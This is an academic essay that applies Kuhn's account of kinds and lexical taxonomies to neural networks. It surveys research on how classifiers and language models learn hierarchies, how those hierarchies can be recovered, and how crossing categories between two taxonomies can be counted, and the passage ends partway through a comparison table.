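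Even if a model strongly tends to extend properties from one member of a category to the others, the category may not be a kind. Kuhn held that the expectations attached to projectable kinds are reasonable, so they should mostly turn out to be true. Suppose that a classifier groups together animals photographed in snow. New facts about one photograph, such as the season, would usually hold for the others, but facts about one animal's diet or anatomy mostly would not. The cluster may therefore be a reasonable way to classify photographs even though it is a poor way to classify animals. To find out what a category is a kind of, if anything, we need to check its members for real properties that played no part in forming the group.

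### Learning by similarity and contrast

In Kuhn's example, a boy named Johnny learns to identify waterfowl by pointing at them and naming them. He calls a goose a swan, his father corrects him, and after a few more mistakes he can identify the birds as well as his father can. Kuhn suggested that this training reprograms part of Johnny's visual processing, so that the length and curve of the neck stand out and other differences fade, though he may still be unable to say what a swan is.

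Kuhn tried to model this with an experimental computer program that turned strings of digits into positions in a space, applying a separate transformation to each digit. He reported no results, writing that the work was in its early stages. According to *Propaganda is All You Need* (Kronlund-Drouault, 2024), the program can no longer be found.

Kuhn's program resembles training on labelled pictures, but it was weaker than a modern network because it handled each digit separately. Suppose the strings have two digits, each 0 or 1, and one kind contains 00 and 11 while the other contains 01 and 10. Let a be the distance a point moves when the first digit changes, and b the distance when the second changes. With ordinary straight-line distance, 00 and 11 are √(a² + b²) apart, while 00 and 01 are b apart. Whatever transformations the program uses, 00 can never be closer to 11 than to 01, which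 belongs to the other kind. A network can separate the two kinds by first combining the digits, for example by working out whether they match. It can therefore group things that share no single surface feature, which allows its categories to differ more from human kinds.

Kuhn also insisted that the machine, like the child, must be told at first what belongs together. In his example, the child Johnny did not discover for himself that there were swans. By this standard, a classifier's labels, and the clusters produced by training on them, are learned in the right way, while the case is weaker for clusters that form without any labels.

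The nouns of a language model are a mixed case. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn accepted that a teacher may describe an example instead of showing it, which seems to allow for learning from text. But the description has to use mostly words the student already has, and a human student learned many of those by encountering the things they name. A model trained only on text starts with no words. Training on pictures as well as text reduces this difference.

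Research on human concepts lends Kuhn some support. Andersen, Barker and Chen (1996), in *Kuhn's mature philosophy of science and cognitive psychology*, compared his account with experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and others. Rosch found that people reliably rank some members of a category as better examples than others. This conflicts with the traditional view that a concept is defined by a list of features that all its members share and nothing else does, since every member should then be an equally good example. The Dani, a people of New Guinea, consistently picked out the best example of a colour even when their language had no name for it. Other psychologists found similar rankings for facial expressions, psychiatric diagnoses and dot patterns. The colour result suggests that a category can be organised around a best example without having a name, which is encouraging for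 anyone looking for kinds inside a network.

However, these rankings do not prove that a concept lacks an exact definition, because people also rank odd numbers as better or worse examples, and "odd number" has one. Some researchers concluded that rankings only reflect how people perform the task, and kept the traditional view of a concept's core.

Andersen and colleagues answer with the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's frames. A frame describes a concept by attributes whose values constrain each other. The frame for "bird" has attributes such as neck and body size, and among wild waterfowl a long neck goes with a large body. Most concepts allow several combinations of values, and the most common ones become the best examples of the concept. In their frame for "celestial body", five attributes with two or three values each allow 162 combinations, and eighteenth-century astronomers recognised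 five kinds among them. Frames also help explain projectability, because someone who knows one value can often infer another.

Andersen and colleagues add in a note that supervised learning in neural networks closely resembles the way Johnny learns. Training divides the network's space into regions, one for each concept, with the best example at the centre. This supports treating clusters as candidate kinds, but it only describes how a network sorts its inputs. Only a test such as property induction can show whether newly learned properties spread within a region.

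### Animals, and a lexicon without a community

Kuhn did not think a taxonomy requires language. In *The Road Since Structure*, he said it might be better to speak of concepts than of words, and he described the underlying mental module as "pre-linguistic and possessed by animals". He presumed that it evolved first for the senses, especially vision, and thought it grew out of an even more basic ability to recognise a thing again by following its path through space and time.

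Cuéllar Jiménez (2024), in *Kuhn*, reports that one of Kuhn's final uses of the no-overlap principle extended it to babies, whose neural systems link an object's movement to space and time and do not allow one object to pass through another. So an image classifier's categories could count as kinds even though it cannot talk. But if it learned only from separate photographs, it has never followed an object along a path, and it lacks the ability that Kuhn thought came first.

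A more serious objection is that a lexicon belongs to a community. Kuhn described it as a module in one person's head, but he held that nobody can fully understand how the module works without considering that person's community. The remark about animals does not answer this objection, because he thought the lexicons of advanced animals also depend partly on education by parents and peers.

A single network isn't part of a community of networks, and its labels come from people who already agree about what a swan is. It therefore seems more like Kuhn's Johnny, a boy still learning from his father to tell swans from geese, than like a member of a foreign community. When Johnny calls a goose a swan, his father corrects him, and nobody supposes that the boy has a rival taxonomy.

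I think the objection largely succeeds for output labels and ordinary nouns. These categories come from us, so human usage is the standard, and we should presume that a departure from it is an error. The objection is weaker for internal groups that nobody taught the network. A network may group pictures in a way that matches no human word, and then there is no human usage to judge the grouping against.

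If a model's category is to count as a kind, it must be possible to misplace something in it, or membership would mean nothing. In a community, other speakers can point out the mistake. For a network, the nearest substitute is failed prediction, as when treating a picture as a member leads to wrong answers about it. Kuhn stressed that the world can provide decisive evidence against hypotheses that do not fit it. Failed prediction is a weaker standard than correction by other speakers, because it can show that a category works badly without showing where its boundary should be.

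We could also try to form a community from several networks. Kuhn required a community's members to have categories with the same structure, and networks trained on the same data from different starting weights may meet this requirement. But these networks never exchange statements, and Kuhn thought that knowledge advances through such exchange. Language models that send each other messages and learn from the replies would be closer to a community in Kuhn's sense, though most of their words would still come from humans.

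It seems reasonable to treat a trained network like one person's lexicon, and to compare its structure with that of a community's lexicon or of another network. This does not require us to treat the network itself as a community.

### Terms that sit on no tree

Even a perfect list of a model's kinds would leave out some of the terms that mattered most to Kuhn. Terms such as "mass" and "force", which he called singletons, have no contrast set and no place on any tree of broader and narrower kinds. Elia, in *Thomas Kuhn*, a review of the last writings, says that Kuhn counted them as neither natural nor artefactual, whereas Mladenović's *Editor's Introduction* places them among the artefactual terms, as mental constructs that nobody can observe.

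A comparison of two hierarchies of categories would leave out Newton's "mass" and Einstein's "mass", one of Kuhn's main examples of revolutionary change. This omission matters a good deal for language models, which use the vocabulary of physics, but hardly matters for image classifiers, which have no label for mass.

Part of the difference can still show up in sets if we sort situations instead of objects. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn explained what students have to unlearn to use "force" as Newton did. For children and Aristotelians, a thrown stone is a typical example of forced motion, while a falling stone and a spinning top move without force. For a Newtonian, all three motions are forced, and only motion in a straight line at constant speed is not.

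Kuhn remembered a lecturer who slid a block of ice across glass to make this point. An Aristotelian would presumably class the gliding block with the thrown stone, since both keep moving after the push ends. A Newtonian, ignoring friction, would say no net force acts on the block. The Aristotelian and Newtonian categories of forced motion therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. The thrown stone belongs to both, the gliding block only to the Aristotelian category, and the falling stone only to the Newtonian one.

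Other differences do not change which things belong to a category. Kuhn gave the example of Ohm's law, under which current equals voltage divided by resistance. Suppose one group of scientists defines resistance as voltage divided by current, so that the law cannot fail, while another measures resistance with a separate instrument, such as a Wheatstone bridge, so that it can. The two groups may agree about every measurement so far. But if someone finds that the ratio of voltage to current changes at high voltage, the first group will say that the resistance has changed and the second that Ohm's law has broken down.

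We could describe this discovery to a language model and see which conclusion it draws. *What Can Cognitive Science Tell Us About Scientific Revolutions?* (Bird, 2012) gives some reason to test inferences this way, because it argues that theories of concepts cannot fully explain scientific revolutions and puts more weight on habits of inference that students acquire from standard problems. An Aristotelian who sees something moving may infer that its motion has a cause, whereas a Newtonian may infer a cause only when the motion changes. Two language models could classify every animal and every planet the same way and still differ over an inference like this.

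## Recovering the hierarchy a model has learned

Once we have decided which of a model's categories count as kinds, we need to find out which kinds contain which. A kind that lies wholly inside another cannot clash with it, while separate kinds directly under the same broader one, such as ducks and swans under "waterfowl", are likely to compete. A mistake about the hierarchy can therefore make us miss a clash or see one that isn't there.

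Researchers find something like a hierarchy of broader and narrower kinds inside ordinary classifiers and language models, even though nobody gives the models one. There is a good mathematical account of why.

### Why networks learn broad distinctions first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses a simple network that has one middle layer and only multiplies and adds. The network takes in an item, such as a canary, and has to predict the item's properties. The paper's example has four items and five properties. The table adds two properties, growing and having roots, to make the arithmetic easier.

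| Item | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every item has three properties. It shares two with the other member of its pair and one with each item in the other pair. To measure how strongly the table supports a distinction, we take an item, add up the properties it shares with everything on its own side (including the three it shares with itself), and subtract those it shares with the other side. This gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 for animals against plants, and 3 − 2 = 1 for the canary against the salmon. The strength of each distinction is the square root of its total, which is about 1.73 for the broad one and 1 for the fine one. These strengths are called singular values of the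 table.

If the network starts with tiny random weights, it learns a distinction of strength s in a time of about (τ/s) × ln(s/ε), where ln is the natural logarithm, ε is the small value from which each distinction starts, and τ depends on the step size and the number of examples. With ε = 0.01, the network learns to tell animals from plants after about 3.0τ and the canary from the salmon after about 4.6τ. A network without a middle layer takes τ × ln(s/ε), which is 5.2τ for animals and plants and 4.6τ for the canary and the salmon, so it does not learn the broad distinction first.

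Between 3.0τ and 4.6τ, the deeper network treats a salmon as an animal but does not yet distinguish it from a canary. Since one of the two animals flies, the network gives the salmon a score of about 0.5 for flying, which later falls to 0. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors with those of children who believe that worms have bones. A hierarchy extracted from a half-trained network will be coarser than one extracted from the same network at the end of training.

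Some categories are too faint for the network to learn at all. Suppose that K items tend to share F features, in a world with N items and M features. Saxe and colleagues define the coherence of this category as

SNR × K × F / √(N × M), where SNR = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)).

Here p is the probability of one of these features inside the category, and q is the background probability. The network fails to learn the category if the category's coherence is 1 or less. In a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, with an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items that share 40 features has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category of 30 items that share 30 features has a coherence of only 0.71.

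The network can still learn categories that violate the no-overlap principle. Saxe and colleagues point out that the properties "male" and "female" cut across the hierarchy of animals and plants, and their network learns such distinctions too. Its representations follow the structure of the properties in the training data, whether those properties form a tree or cut across one another. Kuhn meant the principle as a restriction on which kinds a lexicon can contain, whereas any tree in these networks comes from the data.

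Language models are far more complicated than this network, but the basic result seems to carry over to them. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) built a tree-structured hierarchy into a model's training text and then recovered it by clustering.

### Grouping by mistakes and by distance

The simplest way to recover a classifier's hierarchy is to study its mistakes. Suppose it labels 6% of swans as geese and 4% of geese as swans, an average of 5%. We compute this average for every pair of classes, merge the pair with the highest average into one group, and work out how often the classifier confuses the new group with each remaining class. We repeat this until everything is in one group. The order of the merges gives the hierarchy.

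This method assumes that a classifier confuses things because it treats them as the same broad kind of thing. But it may confuse swans with sailing boats because both are white shapes on water. A very accurate classifier also makes too few mistakes for this method to work, but we can use the probabilities it gives to the wrong labels instead. Averaging the two directions of confusion also hides any difference between them. If a classifier labels many wolves as huskies but no huskies as wolves, "husky" may be its default label for anything that looks like a dog.

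We can apply the same merging procedure to representations. We choose a stage of the network, average the representations of many pictures of each class, measure the distances between the averages, and merge the closest pair. Each of these choices can change the tree. An early stage may group pictures by colour, while a late one groups them by label. Once we have merged some classes, we can measure the distance between two groups using their nearest members, their farthest members, or the average over all pairs. It makes sense to try several versions and trust only the groups that appear in most of them.

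Clustering also assumes that one fixed distance is right for every purpose. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) explains why this is doubtful for people. The psychologist Amos Tversky rejected the idea that similarity is a distance, because people's judgements depend on the context and on which thing is compared with the other. Robert Nosofsky later showed that distances can fit human judgements very well if each dimension gets a different weight in each context. If a network's weighting of its dimensions also changes with context, clustering with a single distance will miss some of its groups.

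### Broad groups in vision models

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, found that vision models often do not have the same broad categories as people, though we might expect them to if networks learn broad distinctions first. They showed people three pictures at a time, asked which was the odd one out, and compared the majority's choice with the one implied by the distances between a model's representations of the pictures. Guessing would match the majority's choice 33% of the time.

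They then adjusted one model to imitate human judgements, used it to produce a large number of artificial judgements, and retrained the other models on these.

| Type of comparison | Before retraining | After retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0–57.7%, but 62.9% for one model | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
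| At the boundary of a category | 82.0–93.7% for classifiers and models trained on pictures with text | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

(The retrained models can score higher than the agreement among people because they only have to match the majority, whereas individuals often differ from it.)

A standard image classifier had the lowest score for broad categories, at 36.1%, which is hardly better than guessing. It still seems to have broad groups of its own, since it placed pictures of lizards close to pictures of some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background. For our purposes, this is more interesting than a model with no hierarchy above its labels, because groups that mix lizards with plants may cut across human ones.

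This result is broadly compatible with the theory of Saxe and colleagues. A network first learns the strongest distinction in its training data, which in photographs may be texture or background. After retraining, the lizards moved closer to the other animals in the model's hierarchy. But the researchers had by then added human judgements to the model, so the new hierarchy does not show what it would have learned from pictures alone.

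Training on language did not remove the gap. The multimodal models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better vision models or slightly better, but clearly worse than the retrained ones. Those models are now old, but *Aligned Machine* (November 2026) still reported only moderate agreement between people and embedding models, which turn text or pictures into representations that can be compared.

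### Asking a language model "is an X a Y?"

We can query a language model about its hierarchy directly. A list of 30 nouns gives 30 × 29 = 870 questions of the form "is an X a Y?", and for each one we record whether "yes" is more probable than "no". We then check whether the answers are transitive and asymmetric, as Hacking's definition of a taxonomy requires. If "yes" is the more probable answer to "is a spaniel a dog?" and "is a dog a mammal?", it should also be the more probable answer to "is a spaniel a mammal?", while "no" should be more probable for "is a mammal a dog?".

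Answers can pass both checks without forming a tree, because a kind may fall under two others that cross. Suppose the model answers that an orca is a mammal, that an orca is a sea animal, that not every mammal is a sea animal, and that not every sea animal is a mammal. These four answers imply that "mammal" and "sea animal" cross. The method can detect this because it allows a noun to have more than one parent. We would still have to check whether the two kinds compete, and these two do not.

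This method assumes that the model's answers are stable. A model may generally tend to say yes, so the list should include many questions to which the answer is clearly no. Its answers may also change with the wording. People's answers are not always transitive either. Someone may agree that a car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture, but deny that a car seat is furniture. A few inconsistencies like this therefore do not show that a model lacks a hierarchy, unless people answer the same questions consistently.

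A larger worry is that a model may repeat "a whale is a mammal" because the sentence appeared often in its training data, while treating whales as fish in everything else it writes about them. To find out whether it does this, we need to look inside the model.

### Directions that encode "kind of"

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) studied the vector, or list of numbers, that a language model stores for each word it can produce in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They looked for a vector for each concept that, when added to the model's internal state, makes words for that concept more likely without affecting unrelated concepts. They proved that, under this definition, the step from a broader concept's vector to a narrower one's must be at a right angle to the broader concept's vector.

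For example, suppose "animal" is (2, 0, 0) and "mammal" is (2, 1, 0). The step between them is (0, 1, 0). Multiplying this by the "animal" vector, number by number, and adding the results gives 0, so the two are at a right angle. The step changes what sort of animal the model represents, but not whether it represents an animal. Park and colleagues confirmed this pattern in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific.

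However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, showed that right angles are almost unavoidable here. The same pattern appeared for random categories of unrelated words, and even for models whose word vectors were random numbers. This is partly because the cosine of the angle between two random vectors in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n. For Gemma 2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, that is about 0.02, and a cosine of 0 is an exact right angle. Park and colleagues also rescaled the space, which pushes the word vectors further towards right angles.

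A small example adapted from the critique makes the problem clear. Suppose a model has only six words, a to f, and each has a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. We invent a kind called "blegg", which contains a, b and c, and a narrower kind called "lant", which contains only a. If each kind's vector is the average of its members, "blegg" is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and the step to "lant" is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0). Their product is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so this made-up hierarchy passes the test. (The critique uses sums instead of averages, which gives −2, but its argument works with averages.)

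The same test cannot detect a crossing. Suppose another kind, "rop", contains a and d. It crosses "blegg", because both contain a, but only "blegg" contains b and only "rop" contains d. Yet "lant" passes the test under "rop" as well. The vector for "rop" is (½, 0, 0, ½, 0, 0), the step to "lant" is (½, 0, 0, −½, 0, 0), and their product is ¼ − ¼ = 0, so the two are at right angles even though the kinds do not form a tree.

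Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, give better evidence that word vectors contain real information about hierarchies. They started from the fact that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. In the curve they fitted for organisms, the association falls to about 29% of its previous value with each further step along the tree. They proved that, for an idealised balanced tree, this pattern of co-occurrence is enough to produce a hierarchy in the vectors. The largest differences separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and smaller ones separate birds from fish.

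They tested the prediction on Gemma 2B and on word2vec, a much simpler method that builds word vectors from co-occurrence. For each suitable starting word, they sampled up to 5,000 small trees from WordNet. In both systems, the vectors matched the prediction far better than when they were shuffled among the words. Their co-occurrence model also reproduced the near-right angles that Park and colleagues reported. So a language model needs no special mechanism for the "kind of" relation to acquire this geometry.

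But these tests provide little evidence about crossings. WordNet allows a noun to have several broader terms. Nava and Wyart kept only one per noun, to make the result a tree, and left out ambiguous words. These choices were reasonable for testing their theory, but they removed the cases where a crossing was most likely to appear.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, asked whether models use such information as well as contain it. They used data on places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each level of each hierarchy, they estimated a linear map (a fixed set of multiplications and additions) from the model's representation of a narrower item to that of its parent. They ran the map backwards to get a vector for each parent, such as "part of France", and assigned each new item to the parent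 whose vector matched it best. For a fair test, they trained on some branches and tested on others. In one case, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

Accuracy is the share of items that this method assigns to the right parent. The second measure, called causality, tests the effect of editing the model's state. For "Paris is part of", the edit subtracts the vector for France and adds the one for Germany, and the test is whether the model then gives "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

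| Model | Accuracy, organisms | Causality, organisms | Accuracy, average of five domains | Causality, average of five domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

For organisms, the researchers could read the right parent from Qwen3 14B four times out of five, but editing the same information changed the model's prediction only about one time in eight. Finding a hierarchy in a model is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it. Still, Sakata and colleagues suggest that the model may use the hierarchy in a form that a linear map cannot capture.

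Vectors learned in one domain remained fairly accurate in many others, but edits based on them mostly stopped working there. If a model uses different directions for animals and for places, we cannot find one "kind of" direction and apply it to every domain.

### Why finding a tree proves little

The method of Sakata and colleagues gives each item exactly one parent, and clustering puts each item in exactly one group at every level. Both methods therefore produce a tree even if some of the model's categories overlap without one containing the other.

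| Animal | Lives | Eats |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | on land | meat |
| Deer | on land | plants |
| Orca | in the sea | meat |
| Manatee | in the sea | plants |

Let the distance between two animals be the number of columns in which they differ. Each animal is then at distance 1 from two of the others and at distance 2 from the third. A clustering program has to start by merging one of four equally close pairs. If it merges the wolf with the deer, it will next merge the orca with the manatee, which neatly divides them into land and sea animals. If it merges the wolf with the orca, it will divide the four just as neatly into meat-eaters and plant-eaters. With real data, a tiny difference in the distances would decide which pair merges first, and the finished tree would not show the other division.

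We can detect the problem by going back to the distances. We can split four things into two pairs in three ways, and for each split we add up the distances within the pairs.

| Pairs | Sum of distances |
|---|---|
| Wolf and deer, orca and manatee | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Wolf and orca, deer and manatee | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Wolf and manatee, deer and orca | 2 + 2 = 4 |

If the distances came from a tree, the two largest sums would be equal, a rule called the four-point condition. For example, suppose a tree has a swan and a goose on one branch and a trout and a herring on another, with a distance of 1 within each branch and 3 between them. Pairing the birds together and the fish together gives 2. Both ways of pairing each bird with a fish give 6, because each crosses between the branches twice. The distances between the land and sea animals don't meet this condition, because their two largest sums are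 4 and 2.

Real distances never fit exactly, so we need a score instead of a yes or no:

(largest sum − middle sum) / (largest sum − smallest sum)

The score is 0 for a perfect tree and 1 for the four animals. If noise changed the sums for the birds and fish from 2, 6 and 6 to 2.1, 5.8 and 6.2, the score would be about 0.10. Thirty kinds form 27,405 sets of four, which a computer can check almost instantly.

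A low score can still be misleading if all the distances are equal, as with the six made-up words. All three sums are then equal too, so the distances fit a tree, but one with no groups in it. We should therefore also require the smallest sum to be clearly below the other two.

A strong division can also hide a weak one. Suppose a network gives habitat three times as much weight as diet, and we measure straight-line distances. The distance is now 1 between animals that differ only in diet, 3 between those that differ only in habitat, and √10, or about 3.16, between those that differ in both. The sums are 2, 6 and 6.32, and the score falls to about 0.08, although the network still encodes diet perfectly. To find the hidden division, we can subtract the average of the land animals from each land animal, do the same for the sea animals, and cluster again. Only the differences in diet remain,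 so the wolf now clusters with the orca.

We could also use a method that does not assume that kinds form a tree. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, looks for a direction and a threshold for each attribute, such as "can fly" or "lays eggs". A kind consists of everything that passes the thresholds for a given set of attributes. These kinds form a lattice, an ordering in which one kind can have several parents that overlap without one containing another. For example, the wolf can belong to both the land animals and the meat-eaters.

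Xiong then used these attributes to predict which WordNet concepts fall under which others. For animals, the method scored 77 in Llama 3.1 8B, 75 in Gemma 7B and 72 in Mistral 7B, while a simpler method based on averages scored between 63 and 67. The scores combine the share of predicted relations that are correct with the share of correct relations that the method finds.

A lattice, too, is partly a product of the method. Any table of things and their attributes yields one, whether or not the model treats the resulting groups as kinds. In this study, another model, GPT-4o, chose the attributes and filled in the table. When Xiong searched for things that are both "horse" and "zebra", the top results included "horse", "pony" and "stallion", although no pony is a zebra. The method seems to detect resemblance as well as shared membership, so it could find overlaps between categories where none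 exist.

A genuine failure of the tree test would not by itself violate Kuhn's rule, because kinds can cross without competing. The test is therefore most useful within a contrast set, such as mammals, birds and fish. If a model's groups for these fail the test, we should look for the animals responsible and check whether the model places any of them in two groups at once.

### When answers and representations disagree

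Sakata and colleagues report that their method, applied to Llama 3.1 8B, correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans but then selected "fish" instead of "mammal" at the next level up. They had kept only relations that the model got right in multiple-choice questions, so the model had apparently classified dolphins as mammals in its answers, even though the method recovered "fish" from its representations.

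The most likely explanation is an error in reading the hierarchy, since for this model the method assigns about a quarter of organisms to the wrong parent. We should repeat the test at other stages of the network and with another method before concluding that the model has two hierarchies.

A network's answers and representations can also differ in structure when the network works perfectly. Saxe and colleagues showed that two networks can give identical answers but arrange items differently inside if their weights start out large. If the weights start out small, both networks end up with nearly the same arrangement, which matches the structure of their answers. But broad distinctions then look stronger in the answers than in the representations. In the example with the canary and the oak, the ratio of the broad distinction to the fine one is 1.73 to 1 in the representations and 3 to 1 in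 the answers. A moderate difference of this sort is not a concern as long as the answers and the representations give the same groups.

A model that gives wrong answers may still have learned the hierarchy. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, compared language models with versions that had received further training on pictures. The further-trained versions often did better on text questions that required knowing what is a kind of what, although the underlying taxonomic knowledge was much the same in both. The models differed in how they represented the questions.

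If the disagreement persists, we should ask which grouping the model uses to make predictions. Kuhn's kinds support expectations about their members, so a grouping that affects those expectations is a better candidate for one of the model's kinds than a grouping that only appears in a diagram. For the dolphin, we could move its representation from the fish towards the mammals and ask the model whether dolphins have gills or produce milk. If the answers change, the model was using the fish grouping at least in part, even though it calls a dolphin a mammal. We should then record both hierarchies and compare each separately with the other system, because averaging them could produce groups that the model never uses. If several different edits change nothing, it is more reasonable to use the hierarchy given by the model's answers.

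## Comparing two taxonomies and counting the crossings

Once we know the kinds and hierarchies of two systems, we can compare them by having both classify the same items. This works even for unnamed clusters, as long as we know which items fall in them.

### The five relations

For each item, we record every kind it falls under in each system, including the broader kinds, so a picture of a swan also counts as a waterfowl and a bird. For every pair of kinds, one from each system, we then count the items in both, only in the first, and only in the second. The relation between the two kinds depends on which of these counts are zero.

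| Relation | In both | Only in the first | Only in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | some | none | none |
| First contains second | some | some | none |
| First is contained in second | some | none | some |
| Disjoint | none | some | some |
| Crossing | some | some | some |

Suppose System 1 sorts 100 items into kind A, with 60 members, and kind B, with 40. System 2 sorts the same items into kinds C and D, also with 60 and 40 members, but C contains three items from B, and D contains three from A.

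| | C (60) | D (40) |
|---|---|---|
| **A (60)** | 57 | 3 |
| **B (40)** | 3 | 37 |

A and C share 57 items, and each has three that the other lacks, so they cross. The other three pairs cross too. When each system puts every item in exactly one kind, a pair crosses whenever its number in the table is above zero but below both its row total and its column total.

Biologists use the same five relations to compare lists of species. *A scalable exemplar-based method for aligning biological taxonomies* (Rees, Franz and Sterner, 2026) describes a program that does this with sample members, since nobody can list every member of a species. If two kinds cross in the sample, they cross in reality, provided the sample members are classified correctly. The other results are less certain. Kinds that look equal in the sample may have any relation except disjoint, and kinds that look disjoint may have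 any of the five.

If 1% of all pictures would reveal a crossing, the chance that 100 random pictures include none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 300 pictures, it falls to about 5%. A crossing that depends on one odd case, like the Earth or the platypus, shows up in far fewer than 1% of pictures, so we should look for odd cases on purpose as well as sampling at random.

When the sample doesn't settle which relation holds, the program of Rees and colleagues chooses one of the other relations rather than a crossing. This makes sense for someone who needs a working list of species, but it would bias our test towards finding no clash, so it is better to record the uncertainty. *Reasoning over Taxonomic Change*, an earlier paper on aligning biological classifications, allows entries such as "equal or containing". The five relations give 32 such combinations, from none of them to all five.

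### Setting a tolerance

Models often output a probability that an item belongs to a kind, so we need a rule for which items count as members. The simplest rule is a cut-off. For example, the text classifier in *Hierarchical Text Classification with LLM-Refined Taxonomies* (Golde, Jedema and colleagues, 2026) assigns a label whenever its probability is above 0.5.

A single cut-off can turn tiny differences in probability into crossings. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, and one system gives a bird a 0.51 probability of being a swan while the other gives it 0.49. For a second bird, the probabilities are reversed. If both systems also classify a third bird as a swan, their swan kinds cross, even though their probabilities for each of the first two birds differ by only 0.02.

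Adding up the probabilities instead doesn't help, because two identical systems can then seem to cross. Suppose both give each of ten birds a 0.5 probability of being a swan. If we treat the two memberships as independent, each bird has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of being a swan only for the first system, and the same chance of being one only for the second. Over ten birds, each system has an expected 2.5 swans that the other lacks.

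Two cut-offs work better. We could count an item as a member above 0.9 and as a non-member below 0.1, and set aside everything in between. These numbers are a choice, so it makes sense to repeat the comparison with others, such as 0.8 and 0.2. We should also report how many items we set aside, because items between two kinds are the most likely to reveal a crossing.

We might also want to ignore a few stray items, which we can do by setting a percentage as a tolerance. One kind then counts as contained in another if less than that percentage of its members fall outside the other. Two kinds count as disjoint if the members they share are less than that percentage of each kind. In the example, three items are 5% of A or C and 7.5% of B or D. All four pairs cross with a tolerance of 2%, three cross with 6%, and none cross with 10%, so anyone who chooses the tolerance after seeing the table can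 get almost any answer.

This second tolerance has a more serious problem. The Mammal Diversity Database, one of the lists that Rees and colleagues compare, has 6,759 species. The platypus is only about 0.015% of that total, so any usable tolerance would exclude it, even though Kuhn's example depends on it. I would therefore use a tolerance only to decide which crossings to look at first, and I would list the items behind every crossing, however few. Deciding whether a small crossing is just a mistake requires separate evidence.

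### Why one score cannot decide

Researchers who compare two classifications usually report a score for how well they agree. A common one is the adjusted Rand index, which looks at pairs of items and asks whether the two systems put the same pairs together. The index is

(pairs together in both − pairs expected by chance) / (maximum − pairs expected by chance).

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Our 100 items form 4,950 pairs. Systems 1 and 2 each put 2,550 pairs together, and 2,268 pairs are together in both. By chance, we would expect 2,550 × 2,550 / 4,950, or about 1,314, to be together in both. The maximum is the average of the two systems' totals, which is 2,550. The index is therefore (2,268 − 1,314) / (2,550 − 1,314), or about 0.77, which most people would call good agreement.

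Suppose that System 3 divides A into four groups of 15 and B into four groups of 10. It puts 600 pairs together, all of which are also together in System 1. Chance would give about 309 and the maximum is 1,575, so the index is (600 − 309) / (1,575 − 309), or about 0.23. This low value suggests poor agreement even though none of the eight groups crosses A or B. Adding all eight groups to System 1 would leave both of its own kinds unchanged.

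Two other scores, homogeneity and completeness, come closer to what we need because they treat splitting and mixing separately. Homogeneity is 1 if each new kind contains items from only one original kind. Completeness is 1 if each original kind stays together in one new kind. Both are based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With System 1 as the original,

homogeneity = 1 − (uncertainty about an item's original kind once we know its new kind) / (uncertainty about its original kind beforehand).

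To calculate completeness, we swap "original" and "new". An item's kind in System 1 has an entropy of −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4), or about 0.97 bits. Knowing its kind in System 2 reduces this to about 0.33 bits, so homogeneity is about 0.66. Completeness is also about 0.66, because both systems have kinds of 60 and 40 items. For System 3, homogeneity is 1 and completeness is about 0.33.

If either homogeneity or completeness is exactly 1, one system only subdivides the other, so no categories cross. If both are below 1, we can't tell from the scores whether any do. For example, McDonough wrongly described two ways of sorting letters, {A}, {B}, {C, D} and {A, B}, {C}, {D}, as cutting across each other. If each letter stands for 25 items, both scores are about 0.67, almost the same as for System 2, but no categories cross.

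A similar problem affects the Robinson–Foulds distance, a measure for whole hierarchies that biologists use to compare evolutionary trees. It counts the groups that appear in only one of the two trees. A stricter count includes only groups that are incompatible with the other tree, meaning they cross at least one of its groups.

| Compared with System 1 | Adjusted Rand index | Homogeneity | Completeness | Groups in only one tree | Incompatible groups | Crossing pairs |
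|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
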